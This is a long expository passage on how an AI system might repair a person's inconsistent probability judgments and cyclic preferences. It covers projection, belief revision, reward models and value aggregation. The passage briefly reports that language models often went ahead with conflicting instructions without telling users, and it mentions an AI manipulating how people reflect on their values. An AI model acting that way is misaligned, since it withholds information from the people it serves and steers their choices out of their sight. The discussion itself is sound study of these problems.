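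| Situation | Credence in a pandemic | Credence in no pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about how a pandemic could start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thinking about a year without one | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each row is coherent, and the contradiction appears only when a system takes one number from each. Projection returns 0.70, which is in neither row, so it describes a state of mind Amira is never in.

Elga and Rayo (2021) argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that fragments describe ordinary people better than a single incoherent set of credences does. A sensible person should never be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, because the first obviously implies the second. But if a single set of credences respects every obvious step in a long proof, it must make the last line at least as probable as the first, even if nobody could see the connection without working through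 the proof. Requiring one set of credences to respect all the obvious implications therefore also requires it to respect some that are far from obvious. With fragments, each obvious step can become available when the person attends to it.

The main danger is that the theory can fit anything. If we add a row for every question, the table only lists what the person said, and a system that learns it is just copying those answers again. Elga and Rayo ask for situations narrow enough to capture the person's reasonable behaviour but broad enough to show a pattern. Two answers from Amira can't establish a pattern, so a developer would need to ask her many questions of each kind and check that the answers fall into two consistent groups. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers fragmentation promising for people who fail to put together what they know, but calls it "still a crude simplification".

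An accurate access table may still not help someone who has to act. Elga and Rayo say that a person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the row for their current situation. That may describe Amira well, but at a vaccine price of 75 million dollars, her two rows lead the ministry to opposite decisions, just as copying her two stated credences did.

This doesn't mean the rows should always be merged. Egan argues in *Seeing and believing* that fragmentation can be better than unity even for a mind with unlimited processing power, depending on how it forms beliefs. For example, if perception produces beliefs instantly but sometimes wrongly, separate fragments could stop a mistake from affecting everything the person does. Elga and Rayo nevertheless conclude that rationality often requires ordinary people to think in ways that make their beliefs more unified.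 A developer has good reason to merge Amira's credences for a single decision, but less reason to delete the originals afterwards.

### Advice instead of description

A developer could avoid this dispute by treating the repaired set as advice. Amira can have good reason to adopt 0.7 and 0.3 even if they have never been her credences, because they are guaranteed to improve her total Brier score. The World Health Organization could truthfully say that she would score better with these credences, without claiming that she already has them.

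But advice doesn't need to stay close to what the person thinks. An adviser who knows how rare flu pandemics are should tell Amira so, which might lower her credence in one from 0.5 to 0.04. It would be strange for that adviser to suggest raising it to 0.7. Closeness to her stated judgments matters mainly if the result is supposed to be *her* opinion, so anyone who treats the repair as advice loses one of the main reasons for choosing the nearest coherent set.

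Good advice must also be something the person can use. De Bona and Staffel say their account of how incoherent people should learn from evidence isn't meant as advice that such people can follow directly. It identifies desirable results but not how to reach them. The same is true of projection. Telling Amira to believe 0.7 gives her a number but no new reason to think a pandemic is likely.

### Is the smallest change the most faithful?

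Pettigrew defends repair with the principle of minimal mutilation, that we should change flawed credences as little as possible. Philosophers also use this principle to explain how people should revise their credences when they learn something new. Suppose a doctor has credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three diagnoses, and a test rules out the first. The nearest coherent credences that assign 0 to the first diagnosis, measured by KL divergence, are 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the same as Bayes' theorem gives.

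The principle is more convincing for learning than for repair. The doctor learns from the test which credence must change and what its new value must be. When Amira's credences clash, we know only that at least one of them must change. Hofweber and colleagues note that rationality requires people to remove contradictions from their beliefs, but that this requirement may not specify how. Minimal mutilation does specify how, but it relies on the assumption that the smallest change in the numbers is the smallest change in the person's opinion.

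That assumption fails when the person has reasons for one number and not for the other. Suppose Amira's 0.5 for a pandemic rests on laboratory work. She thinks a new strain has a 0.5 chance of spreading easily between people, and she is certain that a pandemic will come if and only if it does. Her 0.1 for no pandemic was a guess. If we repair all three credences together and keep the link between the strain and the pandemic fixed, projection gives both the strain's spread and the pandemic 0.63, the average of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 (1 minus her guess). This raises her credence that the strain will spread, although she has no new laboratory evidence. She would probably regard replacing the guess with 0.5 as a smaller change, even though it moves that number by 0.4.

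A credence also doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. A person who has tossed a coin a thousand times and a person who has no idea whether it is fair may both give heads 0.5, but a few more tosses should change the second person's credence much more than the first's. If Amira's 0.5 means "I have no idea", then 0.1 is her only informative answer, and the most faithful repair may be to give a pandemic 0.9. If she has good evidence for 0.5, the most faithful repair may be to keep it.

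A small numerical change can also make a large difference to what a person believes. Projection lowered the doctor's credence in the third diagnosis from 0.05 to 0, which was the smallest of the three changes but the only one that ruled out a diagnosis.

Weights can account for some of this, but to set them the developer must find out what supports each judgment, and that information determines the answer more than the principle of minimal mutilation does. The principle is a reasonable default for a system that has only the numbers, but a system that can also learn the person's reasons should use them.

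### How could we test whether a repair is faithful?

One test is whether the repaired credences predict the person's choices, which fits Maher's view that credences are whatever makes best sense of preferences. Suppose we offer Amira tickets that pay $1 if there is a pandemic and tickets that pay $1 if there isn't, equally often and at prices spread evenly from $0 to $1. If she acts on her stated credences, she pays up to 50 cents for a pandemic ticket and up to 10 cents for a no-pandemic ticket. Repairing her credence in a pandemic to 0.70 predicts limits of 70 and 30 cents, which gets 20% of her choices wrong. Every other repair from 0.50 to 0.90 has the same error rate, because moving one predicted limit closer to her actual limit moves the other equally far away.

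We can break the tie by counting large mistakes more heavily. We measure the error of a wrong prediction as the gap between the ticket's price and the most Amira would pay. The repair to 0.70 then does best, with an average error of 2 cents per ticket. This justifies squared distance in terms of her choices, but only for this mixture of tickets. If three quarters of the tickets were on a pandemic, a repair to 0.50 would mispredict 10% of her choices and a repair to 0.90 would mispredict 30%.

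Prediction also can't show that repairing Amira's credences makes them more faithful to what she believes, because her unrepaired credences would predict every one of these choices. It can still help a developer choose between repairs.

Another test, which suits Konek's approach, is whether the repair keeps the person's beliefs in the same order of likelihood. Amira thinks a pandemic is more likely than no pandemic. A repair to 0.50 fails because it makes them equally likely, while 0.70, 0.75 and 0.83 all pass. Adding other beliefs can change the result. Suppose she also gives 0.6 to a cut in the ministry's budget and 0.2 to the closure of a vaccine factory, so she thinks the budget cut is more likely than a pandemic and the closure is more likely than no pandemic. If those two credences stay the same, no repair can keep both comparisons, because the first requires a pandemic credence below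 0.6 and the second requires one above 0.8.

We could instead ask whether the repair keeps the judgments that the person is surest of. This test almost always favours keeping one judgment and changing the other over a compromise that changes both. The result also depends on what "surest" means. Amira's 0.1 is closer to certainty than her 0.5, which suggests keeping the 0.1 and giving a pandemic 0.90. But if she has studied the pandemic carefully and only guessed at the alternative, she is surer of her 0.5, in the sense that she would be more reluctant to change it.

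The table applies these three tests to Amira's candidate repairs. The errors assume equal numbers of both kinds of ticket.

| Repaired credence in a pandemic | Average error in predicting her choices | Is a pandemic still more likely than not? | Which stated credence stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (keep the first judgment) | 4.0 cents | No | 0.5 in a pandemic |
| 0.70 (squared distance) | 2.0 cents | Yes | Neither |
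| 0.75 (binary KL) | 2.1 cents | Yes | Neither |
| 0.83 (generalized KL) | 2.9 cents | Yes | Neither |
| 0.90 (keep the second judgment) | 4.0 cents | Yes | 0.1 in no pandemic |

If Amira is surest of her 0.5, the repair that keeps this firmest judgment is also the only one that fails the test of order, and it ties for worst at predicting her choices. A developer who calls a repair faithful therefore has to say which test it passed. If a program will make small purchases for Amira, predicting her choices matters most. Her firmest judgments matter more in a published statement of expert opinion, because she will have to defend them.

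The remaining test is whether Amira endorses the repair after thinking about it. She might accept 0.70, or say that the 0.1 was careless and keep her 0.5. She might also remember how rare pandemics are and choose 0.04, which none of the repairs would produce. Unlike the other tests, this one can take her reasons into account, but thinking about the question may change her opinion as well as reveal it.

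Two of Elga and Rayo's examples help separate these possibilities. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", although they know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. When the answer comes to them, they are using information they already had. In the other example, Dr Watson has seconds to solve a logic problem he has never considered, and he can look at a note with the answer on it. If he looks, he learns something from the note.

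If Amira reaches 0.04 by recalling what she knows about past pandemics, there is some reason to think the number represents what she believed before, even though she hadn't applied that knowledge to the question. If she accepts 0.70 only because a program suggested it, she has taken the program's advice. The World Health Organization could publish either number as her present view, but it would have little reason to say she had believed 0.70 all along.

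## Should the AI ask the person, or keep several answers open?

The AI should ask the person how to repair their incoherent judgments when the choice of repair would change a decision that matters. If every reasonable repair leads to the same decision, the AI can usually leave the question open.

Language models have often neither asked the person nor kept several answers open. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models from 2024 and 2025 conflicting instructions, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences and at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was good at spotting conflicts when asked to look for them, but when it only had to carry out the instructions, it told the user about the conflict just 45% of the time. GPT-4o went ahead without comment in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. A model that treated Amira's credences this way would repair them without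 telling her.

### How people resolve a contradiction

If the AI asked Amira, she might not choose the smallest change. Projection follows the principle that we should change beliefs as little as possible. So does AGM, the standard logical theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. AGM uses no probabilities, because it deals with beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't.

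The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations for changing a set of beliefs. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction removes a belief, along with as few others as possible, so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. Revision adds a belief that may contradict the old ones, after first using contraction to remove its negation.

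Suppose someone believes that sugary drinks give people energy and that a certain drink contains sugar, then learns that the drink gave them no energy. They have to give up either the general rule or the belief that the drink contains sugar. Logic permits either choice, so Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are and giving up the least useful first. General rules such as laws of nature explain more than single facts do, so people should usually keep the rule.

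In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues gave each of three groups nine everyday problems like this one. The percentages leave out the 11% to 13% of answers that the researchers couldn't classify.

| Study | People | Task | Non-minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explain the contradiction | 83% |
| 2 | 60 | Read an explanation, then say which beliefs to keep, alter or discard | 86% |
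| 3 | 60 | Do the same with rules about particular people and things | 67% |

In the first two studies, giving up a fact normally counted as a minimal change, and altering or giving up a rule as a non-minimal one. Most people altered or gave up the rule, saying, for example, that a sugary drink may not give energy to someone with a metabolic disorder.

These two results are weaker evidence against minimal change than they appear from the percentages. As Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge, some classical versions of the theory allow people to give up either the rule or the fact. "Sugary drinks give people energy" is also only a loose generalization. The instructions also encouraged people to rely on explanations, because they presented the new information as true and either asked for an explanation or supplied one.

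The third study counted changes directly. Participants read separate rules about orange juice and cola, and about Tom and Sarah, then learned that orange juice had not given Tom energy. One change was enough to restore consistency in problems of this type, but people made 2.14 on average. In the most complex problems, where two changes were enough, they made 3.81. However, participants had also read that metabolic disorders can stop sugary drinks from providing energy. Anyone who concludes that Tom has such a disorder should also doubt that cola will give him energy, which makes two changes. So people may be making a small change to their picture of the world that affects several statements.

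Amira might also explain that by "no pandemic" she meant a quiet year, without serious flu of any kind. Her credences would then be 0.5 in a pandemic, 0.1 in a quiet year and, by implication, 0.4 in a bad flu season without a pandemic. These add up to 1, so neither of her numbers has to change. Projection can't find this answer, because it assumes that "pandemic" and "no pandemic", as she used the terms, cover every possibility.

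An AI could suggest explanations, but they might be wrong. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, asked 13 models to reconcile pairs of statements such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", which could both be true if she buys it for her colleagues. Another model judged that the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded with 63% of 195 pairs. An explanation succeeded if it would remove the contradiction, whether or not it was true. Amira might accept a plausible suggestion that had nothing to do with what she meant, so a system should ask for her explanation before offering its own.

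### What asking costs

People often change their answers when they see a conflict. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then let them reconsider choices that conflicted. Some students had chosen differently when the same options were presented in another way. Others had chosen in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, conflicts between presentations fell from 22% of possible cases to 8%, and circles fell from 38% to 5%.

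The survey took between 53 and 73 minutes on average and covered only one kind of decision. Few people would spend that long on every topic they discuss with an AI.

The students may also have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check, Benjamin and colleagues asked them to reconsider choices that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones. So being asked to reconsider doesn't by itself make people change their answers, but they might still take a visible conflict as a hint that they have made a mistake.

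The way a system presents the conflict can also affect the answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices between gambles had broken those rules. Many people revised their choices to follow the rules. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the presentation by leaving out some deliberately implausible rules that might have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and by lining up the gambles' payoffs so that people could see what they might regret missing. Of the violations they could clearly classify, nearly 70% were deliberate, meaning that people kept their choices and ended up rejecting the rule.

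Someone who keeps a contradiction may not have understood it. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. They suggest that violations of the more complex rules may be hard to recognise even when someone points them out. Amira can easily see that 0.5 and 0.1 don't add up to 1, but it is harder to see why 0.8 for warm, 0.7 for rainy and 0.35 for both can't all be right. A system should therefore explain the rule before it treats a refusal to change as a considered opinion.

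Sometimes the person has no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which someone had given different ratings to the same AI response. It classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the material gave people no basis for a stable preference, and 14 as preferences people constructed while answering. Asking again in such cases may just produce another unstable answer. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends letting people mark answers as tentative and revise them later. If Amira could mark her 0.1 "not sure", the system could give that number less weight.

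Resolving the conflict also doesn't make Amira better informed, unless the question reminds her how rare pandemics are. She could keep her 0.5 and change her 0.1 to 0.5 without learning anything about flu. Her Brier penalty would then be 0.50 whatever happens, which is worse than her original 0.26 if a pandemic comes. She would lose the guarantee that projection would have given her. Her coherence would also no longer be a sign of knowledge, as happened with many students who answered related questions together.

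### Keeping several answers

A system that can't ask Amira could keep several coherent answers instead of choosing one, such as the repaired credences of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.83 in a pandemic. If the vaccine would save 100 million dollars in a pandemic, the expected gain from buying it, in millions, is:

| Price | Credence 0.70 | Credence 0.75 | Credence 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +10 | +15 | +23 |
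| 75 | −5 | 0 | +8 |
| 90 | −20 | −15 | −7 |

All three candidates imply that the ministry should buy at 60 million and should not buy at 90 million, so in both cases it can decide without knowing which repair is best. At 75 million, the candidates give different answers, and the ministry needs another way to decide.

The ministry could buy a contract only when there is an expected gain under every candidate credence. This rule protects it from a sure loss, because someone with any one of those credences would expect to gain from everything it buys. But the ministry could miss a sure gain. Suppose one contract costs 72 million and returns 100 million if a pandemic comes, and another costs 20 million and returns 100 million if no pandemic comes. The ministry refuses the first because it is worth only 70 million at the lowest candidate credence. It refuses the second because the chance of no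 pandemic is only 17% at the highest candidate credence, so the contract is worth only 17 million. Together, the contracts would have cost 92 million and returned 100 million for certain.

The result also depends on which candidates the system includes. Lindley and colleagues suggest that one could start with every value between those the person's answers imply. For someone who gives an event a probability of 0.62 and its negation 0.34, the range is 0.62 to 0.66. For Amira, it is 0.5 to 0.9, so her candidates would conflict over a much wider range of prices.

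That wide range would be her actual opinion if her numbers were only buying prices, which act as lower bounds on a probability. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2021), in *How to assess coherent beliefs*, study belief functions, which give every event such a lower bound. But judgments that add up to more than 1, as the intelligence analysts' probabilities for the four tribes did on average, can't all be lower bounds, so a system would still have to correct them.

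### Repairing only what a decision needs

A system could instead store Amira's original judgments and repair only those that a particular decision needs. It can then redo the repair if she explains herself later, and the calculation stays small.

The problem is that two decisions may need different judgments. Suppose Amira also gives a credence of 0.4 to "hospitals will have to open their pandemic wards", which is true exactly when a pandemic comes. For the vaccine decision, the system repairs her 0.5 and 0.1 by squared distance and gets a pandemic credence of 0.70. The ministry therefore buys the vaccine for 65 million.

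An insurer then offers the ministry 50 million in return for covering 100 million of the insurer's costs if the wards open. This time, the system repairs her credences of 0.5 in a pandemic and 0.4 in the wards opening, and gets 0.45. The expected cost is 45 million, so the ministry accepts.

| Ministry's gain or loss, in millions of dollars | Pandemic comes | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, bought for 65 | +35 | −65 |
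| Insurer's costs, covered for 50 | −50 | +50 |
| Total | −15 | −15 |

Each repair was coherent, but the ministry loses 15 million whatever happens. If the system had repaired all three judgments together, it would have arrived at 0.60, and the ministry would have refused both offers. Lindley and colleagues write that in the spirit of coherence "a problem is not considered in isolation".

The system could avoid the loss by keeping the 0.70 once the ministry had acted on it, because the ministry would then refuse the insurer's offer. But if the insurer's offer had come first, the system would have kept 0.45 and the ministry would have refused the vaccine, so the ministry's choices would depend on the order of the offers. It is safer to repair all the judgments that bear on the same event together, even if the current decision needs only some of them.

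### When is it worth asking?

The table compares the three approaches, assuming that the repairs for single decisions use squared distance.

| | Ask the person | Keep several answers | Repair for one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No guarantee, but the person may add knowledge | Depends on which answer the system finally uses | Total Brier score improves for the judgments in each repair |
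| Fidelity | High if the explanation is the person's own | Avoids claiming a precise opinion the person may not have | Keeps the original judgments, but acts on numbers the person never gave |
| Effort for the person | High | None | None |
| Ability to check the result | The person sees the conflict and chooses the change | The person sees the range, but may not know what set its limits | The person can check each repair, but may miss clashes between decisions |

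A system can combine these approaches by storing the original judgments, calculating several repairs when a decision comes up, and asking the person only if the repairs lead to different choices. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes a similar rule for AI agents, in which the agent checks before each step whether it is unsure about a preference that matters to the current decision, and must ask the user if it is. At a vaccine price of 75 million, choosing the wrong repair could cost the ministry an expected 8 million, which easily justifies taking an hour of Amira's time to ask her.

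If the vaccine costs 60 million, all three repairs favor the ministry buying it, so the system wouldn't ask Amira. But the repairs all come from the same two numbers, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for buying. She would have no chance to say that pandemics are rare and that, on reflection, she would put the probability at 0.04. At that probability, the vaccine would save an expected 4 million and cost 60 million. When a mistake would be this expensive, the system should show her the numbers even if every repair supports the same decision.

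## What changes when the inconsistent judgments are about values?

A program can repair inconsistent value judgments with the same arithmetic it uses for inconsistent credences, but the repair is guaranteed to make the value judgments more accurate only if there are correct answers about value. If there aren't, the case for repairing someone's values has to rest on what the person would accept, or on what goes wrong when a program acts on the contradictions.

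### Preferences that go round in a circle

The best-known contradiction in preferences is a cycle. Suppose Rosa compares three of a chatbot's answers to a medical question. She prefers A to B because it is kinder, B to C because it is more thorough, and C to A because it is shorter. She has a reason for each choice, but no ranking of the answers fits all three choices.

Rosa breaks the rule of transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The usual argument for the rule resembles the Dutch book. If A, B and C were goods, and Rosa would pay a cent to swap one for another she prefers, a trader could give her B for C, then A for B, then C for A, charging a cent each time. She would end up with the C she started with and three cents less, and the trader could begin again.

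Rosa can avoid the problem by refusing to trade, just as Amira can by refusing to bet. A chatbot that has to give Rosa one of the three answers can't avoid it so easily, because whichever answer it gives, she prefers another.

### How a reward model removes the cycle

Developers usually turn people's choices into a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, says that someone chooses A over B with probability

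e^a/(e^a + e^b),

where *a* and *b* are the scores. The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds of the choice. Scores can't go round in a circle, so fitting them removes any cycle.

Suppose Rosa also says how strong her preferences are. She prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 3, and C to A by 1. If these were differences between scores a, b and c, they would add up to zero, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Hers add up to 7. Projection by squared distance, the same repair as for credences, subtracts a third of that total from each.

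| Preference | Stated strength | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 2/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −4/3 |

The repaired scores are 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C. Only the differences matter, so adding the same number to all three would change nothing.

The repair reverses Rosa's preference between A and C. She preferred C by 1, but the scores put A ahead by 4/3. At least one of her preferences had to change, and this was the weakest, so the result seems reasonable. But projection can reverse more preferences than necessary. If her strengths had been 3, 1 and 1, projection would have subtracted 5/3 from each and reversed both of the weaker preferences, although reversing either one would have removed the cycle.

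Developers normally fit the scores by maximum likelihood instead of least squares, which amounts to repairing the choice probabilities by transposed binary KL. If Rosa's strengths are log-odds, she chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and C over A 73% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted scores are about 0.30, 0 and −0.30. The model then predicts that she will choose A over C 65% of the time, which reverses her weakest preference, and A over B only 57% of the time, which makes her seem nearly indifferent between them.

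### When can scores represent people's choices?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no ties, a reward model can agree with the majority's choice between every two answers if and only if those choices contain no cycle. Without a cycle, a developer can rank the answers and give higher-ranked ones higher scores, but a cycle would require some answer to score higher than itself. The proof requires only that the more popular answer in each pair gets the higher score, so a different formula for turning scores into probabilities wouldn't help.

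The same reasoning applies to one person whose choices form a cycle, but a group can have a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. By contrast, averaging coherent people's credences about the same events always gives a coherent result. A reward model that removes a cycle like this one is settling a disagreement between the raters, not correcting a mistake any of them made.

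Liu and colleagues also show that when at least three raters rank answers independently and at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. This holds even when some answers are more popular than others, within fixed limits. With only three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle.

Real raters' rankings are far from random because raters share many standards. Nearly all of them would put gibberish last, for example. A single cycle among thousands of answers also makes perfect agreement impossible. The result therefore shows that a reward model will usually get some choices wrong, but not that it will get many wrong.

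### Keeping the cycle

A developer can avoid scoring answers by learning how often people prefer one answer to another. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, uses these probabilities to train a model whose answers do as well as possible against any rival model's. When preferences form a cycle, a rival can beat any fixed answer, so the best strategy is to vary the answers.

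In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) propose a procedure that moves from answer to answer. At each step, the chance of moving to an answer is proportional to how often the original model gives it, multiplied by *e* to the power of how strongly people prefer it to the current one. After enough steps, the share of time spent on each answer stabilizes.

The table applies these methods to Rosa's preferences, treating the strengths as log-odds and assuming that the original model gives each answer equally often. In the first two rows, training can change the model without limit. In the third, training penalizes the model for moving away from the original.

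| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares scores, no limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning, no limit | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Least-squares scores, with a penalty | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| Markov chain | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Both methods that keep the cycle produce C much more often than using the scores alone does, because Rosa prefers C to A. Koriyama and Liang show that when the cyclic part of people's preferences is small, the first step of their procedure has nearly the same effect as training on average scores, and the next step adds most of the effect of the cycle. The cyclic part of Rosa's preferences is large. Her scores explain only 2/3 of a point of her 3-point preference for A over B, and the cycle explains the other 7/3.

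*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a score for each answer and a separate record of the cycles. With a small language model, this improved results on a test of reward models by 1.23%.

That gain is modest, and better predictions of people's choices don't show that a chatbot should act on the cycles. If Rosa chose C over A only because she was tired by the third comparison, a model that keeps the cycle preserves her mistake. In a medical chatbot, the mixture could also give different answers to patients who ask the same question, which matters little if only the tone differs but a great deal if the answers recommend different treatments.

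### Is there anything for the repair to be accurate about?

The accuracy theorem for projection assumes there is a truth against which to measure error. A pandemic will either happen or not, but it is less obvious that there is a correct amount by which answer A is better than answer B.

If there are correct scores, the guarantee still holds. The differences between any set of scores add up to zero around the circle, so the possible sets of differences form a plane. The repair projects Rosa's judgments onto that plane, which by Pythagoras' theorem reduces their squared error by 3 × (7/3)², or about 16.3, whatever the correct scores are. Suppose C is really better than A by 1, and A is better than B by 3. Rosa's stated judgments then have a squared error of 49, all from her preference for B over C, and the repaired ones have an error of 32.7. The total error falls even though the repair reverses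 her correct preference for C over A.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. They could use this argument to defend repairing moral judgments, but they would also have to assume that goodness comes in amounts, that "better than" can never form a cycle, and that squared errors in those amounts are what matters. Even then, the repair would not correct a consistent prejudice, such as ranking the interests of every foreigner below those of every compatriot, because that ranking contains no cycle to remove.

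Anti-realists deny that there are such independent moral facts, so they can't say that a repair brings someone's values closer to them. They can still appeal to facts about the person, such as which answer Rosa would choose after careful thought. If scores can represent those later choices, the guarantee applies, but it is then about how well the repair predicts what Rosa would choose. An anti-realist could also defend the repair on practical grounds, because it stops a program acting for her from paying for a series of trades that leaves her where she started.

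### Is there a true preference underneath?

Behavioural economists have a similar problem, because they want to judge policies by people's preferences but find that people choose inconsistently. Many treat the inconsistencies as errors and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They object that it assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences would show if psychology didn't interfere. Economists who purify preferences assume this inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks.

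For example, suppose Rosa takes cake when the canteen puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even if she knew everything about both foods, paid full attention and had perfect self-control, she might still want whichever was in front. She can't work out which one to want more by good reasoning alone. A purifier might say that at least one of her choices must be a mistake, because position is irrelevant. But to say that she truly prefers fruit, we have to suppose that an inner Rosa has already ranked them.

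*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying people's preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. The paper distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be defined as those that meet the standards of structural rationality, even if no part of the person reasons perfectly.

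This avoids the implausible psychology, but structural rationality rules out Rosa's cycle without determining which ranking is hers. The rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are all consistent, and each keeps two of her three choices.

We can't settle the question from her behaviour alone either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recounts Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's proof that we can't separate people's errors from their aims this way, even if we prefer simple explanations. The same choices fit someone who pursues her goals fairly well and someone who tries to defeat her own goals. A system needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake before it can learn what a person wants.

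Some of those assumptions are safe. If Rosa picks a drink because the label wrongly says it has no sugar, we can identify the error without checking whether her preferences are consistent. Purification is much more convincing in cases like this than when the inconsistency is the only evidence of an error. When people reconsider inconsistent choices, they don't always conclude that they made an error. The Cornell students dropped most of their circular choices, but the people Herweg and colleagues studied often stood by choices that broke the rules.

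### Should the AI follow rules instead of choices?

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues that developers should prefer explicit rules to imitating what people do. People often agree that preferences should be transitive but then make circular choices, especially when there are many options. Rodemann and colleagues think this usually happens because people lose track, so an AI that imitated these choices would copy their confusion instead of serving their interests.

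One recommended method of asking questions prevents preference cycles by skipping any pair whose order already follows by transitivity from earlier answers. If Rosa says she prefers A to B and B to C, the system infers that she prefers A to C and never asks her to compare them.

The trouble is that Rosa actually prefers C to A, and the system would never find out. The result also depends on which questions it asks first:

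| First two questions | Inferred without asking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | A over C | A, B, C |
| B or C, then C or A | B over A | B, C, A |
| C or A, then A or B | C over B | C, A, B |

Any of the three answers can come first. Least-squares projection at least uses all of Rosa's judgments, so the order of the questions doesn't affect its result if her answers stay the same. A system that inferred preferences this way could reveal the cycle by checking a few of its inferences with her.

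Rodemann and colleagues also compare two ways of generating text from the same language model. One scored higher on similarity to human writing, and the other scored higher on fixed standards of coherence and variety. Human readers preferred the second, with 66% choosing it for coherence and 59% for fluency. So imitating human writing doesn't always produce the text people prefer to read. But the test uses human preferences to decide which measure was right, so it is weak evidence for replacing preferences with rules.

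Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basic target for a different reason. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a list of their choices leaves out much of what matters. Some values may also have no common scale. If Rosa can't say how much thoroughness would make up for a lack of kindness, any score that combines the two assumes a trade-off she hasn't given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that allow two options to be incomparable, and they argue that an AI tool can be consistent within one task without a single ranking of everything.

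They propose aligning an AI with the standard that fits its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate and agree on that standard. A good medical assistant might have to include every serious warning, keep the answer short enough for a worried patient to follow, and be kind within those limits. Under that standard, Rosa's cycle may not need repair, since the developer can learn from her three reasons what to balance.

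This seems the better approach when people can explain their choices. But they can also contradict themselves about what a good assistant should do. Someone might say that an assistant should always tell the truth and never frighten a patient, then meet a case where it can't do both.

### Armstrong's way of combining one person's values

Armstrong, who works on AI safety, has proposed a method for turning one person's contradictory values into a single goal for an AI. He prefers an adequate method that covers all of a person's values, even with some arbitrary choices, to more elegant theories that he thinks leave too much out.

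The AI gives each value a weight from 0 to 100, rates how far the value supports or opposes a goal from −1 to 1, and multiplies the weight by the rating. Suppose it gives a weight of 60 to "I like eating bacon" and 40 to "I want to keep slim", and each value fully supports its own goal. If the only options are always eating bacon and never eating it, always eating it scores higher, by 60 to 40.

People also have values about their values, and Armstrong includes these. Suppose the person believes, with a weight of 30, that short-term values matter less, and this counts fully against the love of bacon. The weight on bacon then falls from 60 to 30, so slimness outweighs it.

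But values can also support or oppose one another in a circle. Armstrong therefore puts all the values in an order, lets each one change only those after it, and averages the results over every possible order. The belief about short-term values comes before the love of bacon in half of the orders, so bacon's average weight is 45, halfway between 30 and 60, and bacon wins again. The person's diet therefore depends on the averaging rule, even though they may have no opinion about that rule. Armstrong would let people who have opinions about the method change it.

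Armstrong also wants the AI to use the weights that people would give their values after thinking about them. Those weights can depend on how someone raises the subject. A person who has never considered liposuction might oppose it after reading that "lazy people can cheat" with it, but welcome it after reading that efficient people use it. Armstrong proposes averaging over possible futures in which the person has thought about the question and the AI hasn't manipulated them. He acknowledges that defining those futures is a critical unsolved problem.

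Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest why it may be so hard. They review evidence that people often form preferences while answering, and they argue that asking about a preference influences it. If so, there may be no future in which the person reflects on liposuction without being influenced by how the subject came up. A developer could still rule out the worst cases, such as an AI that chooses whichever wording makes its own task easier.

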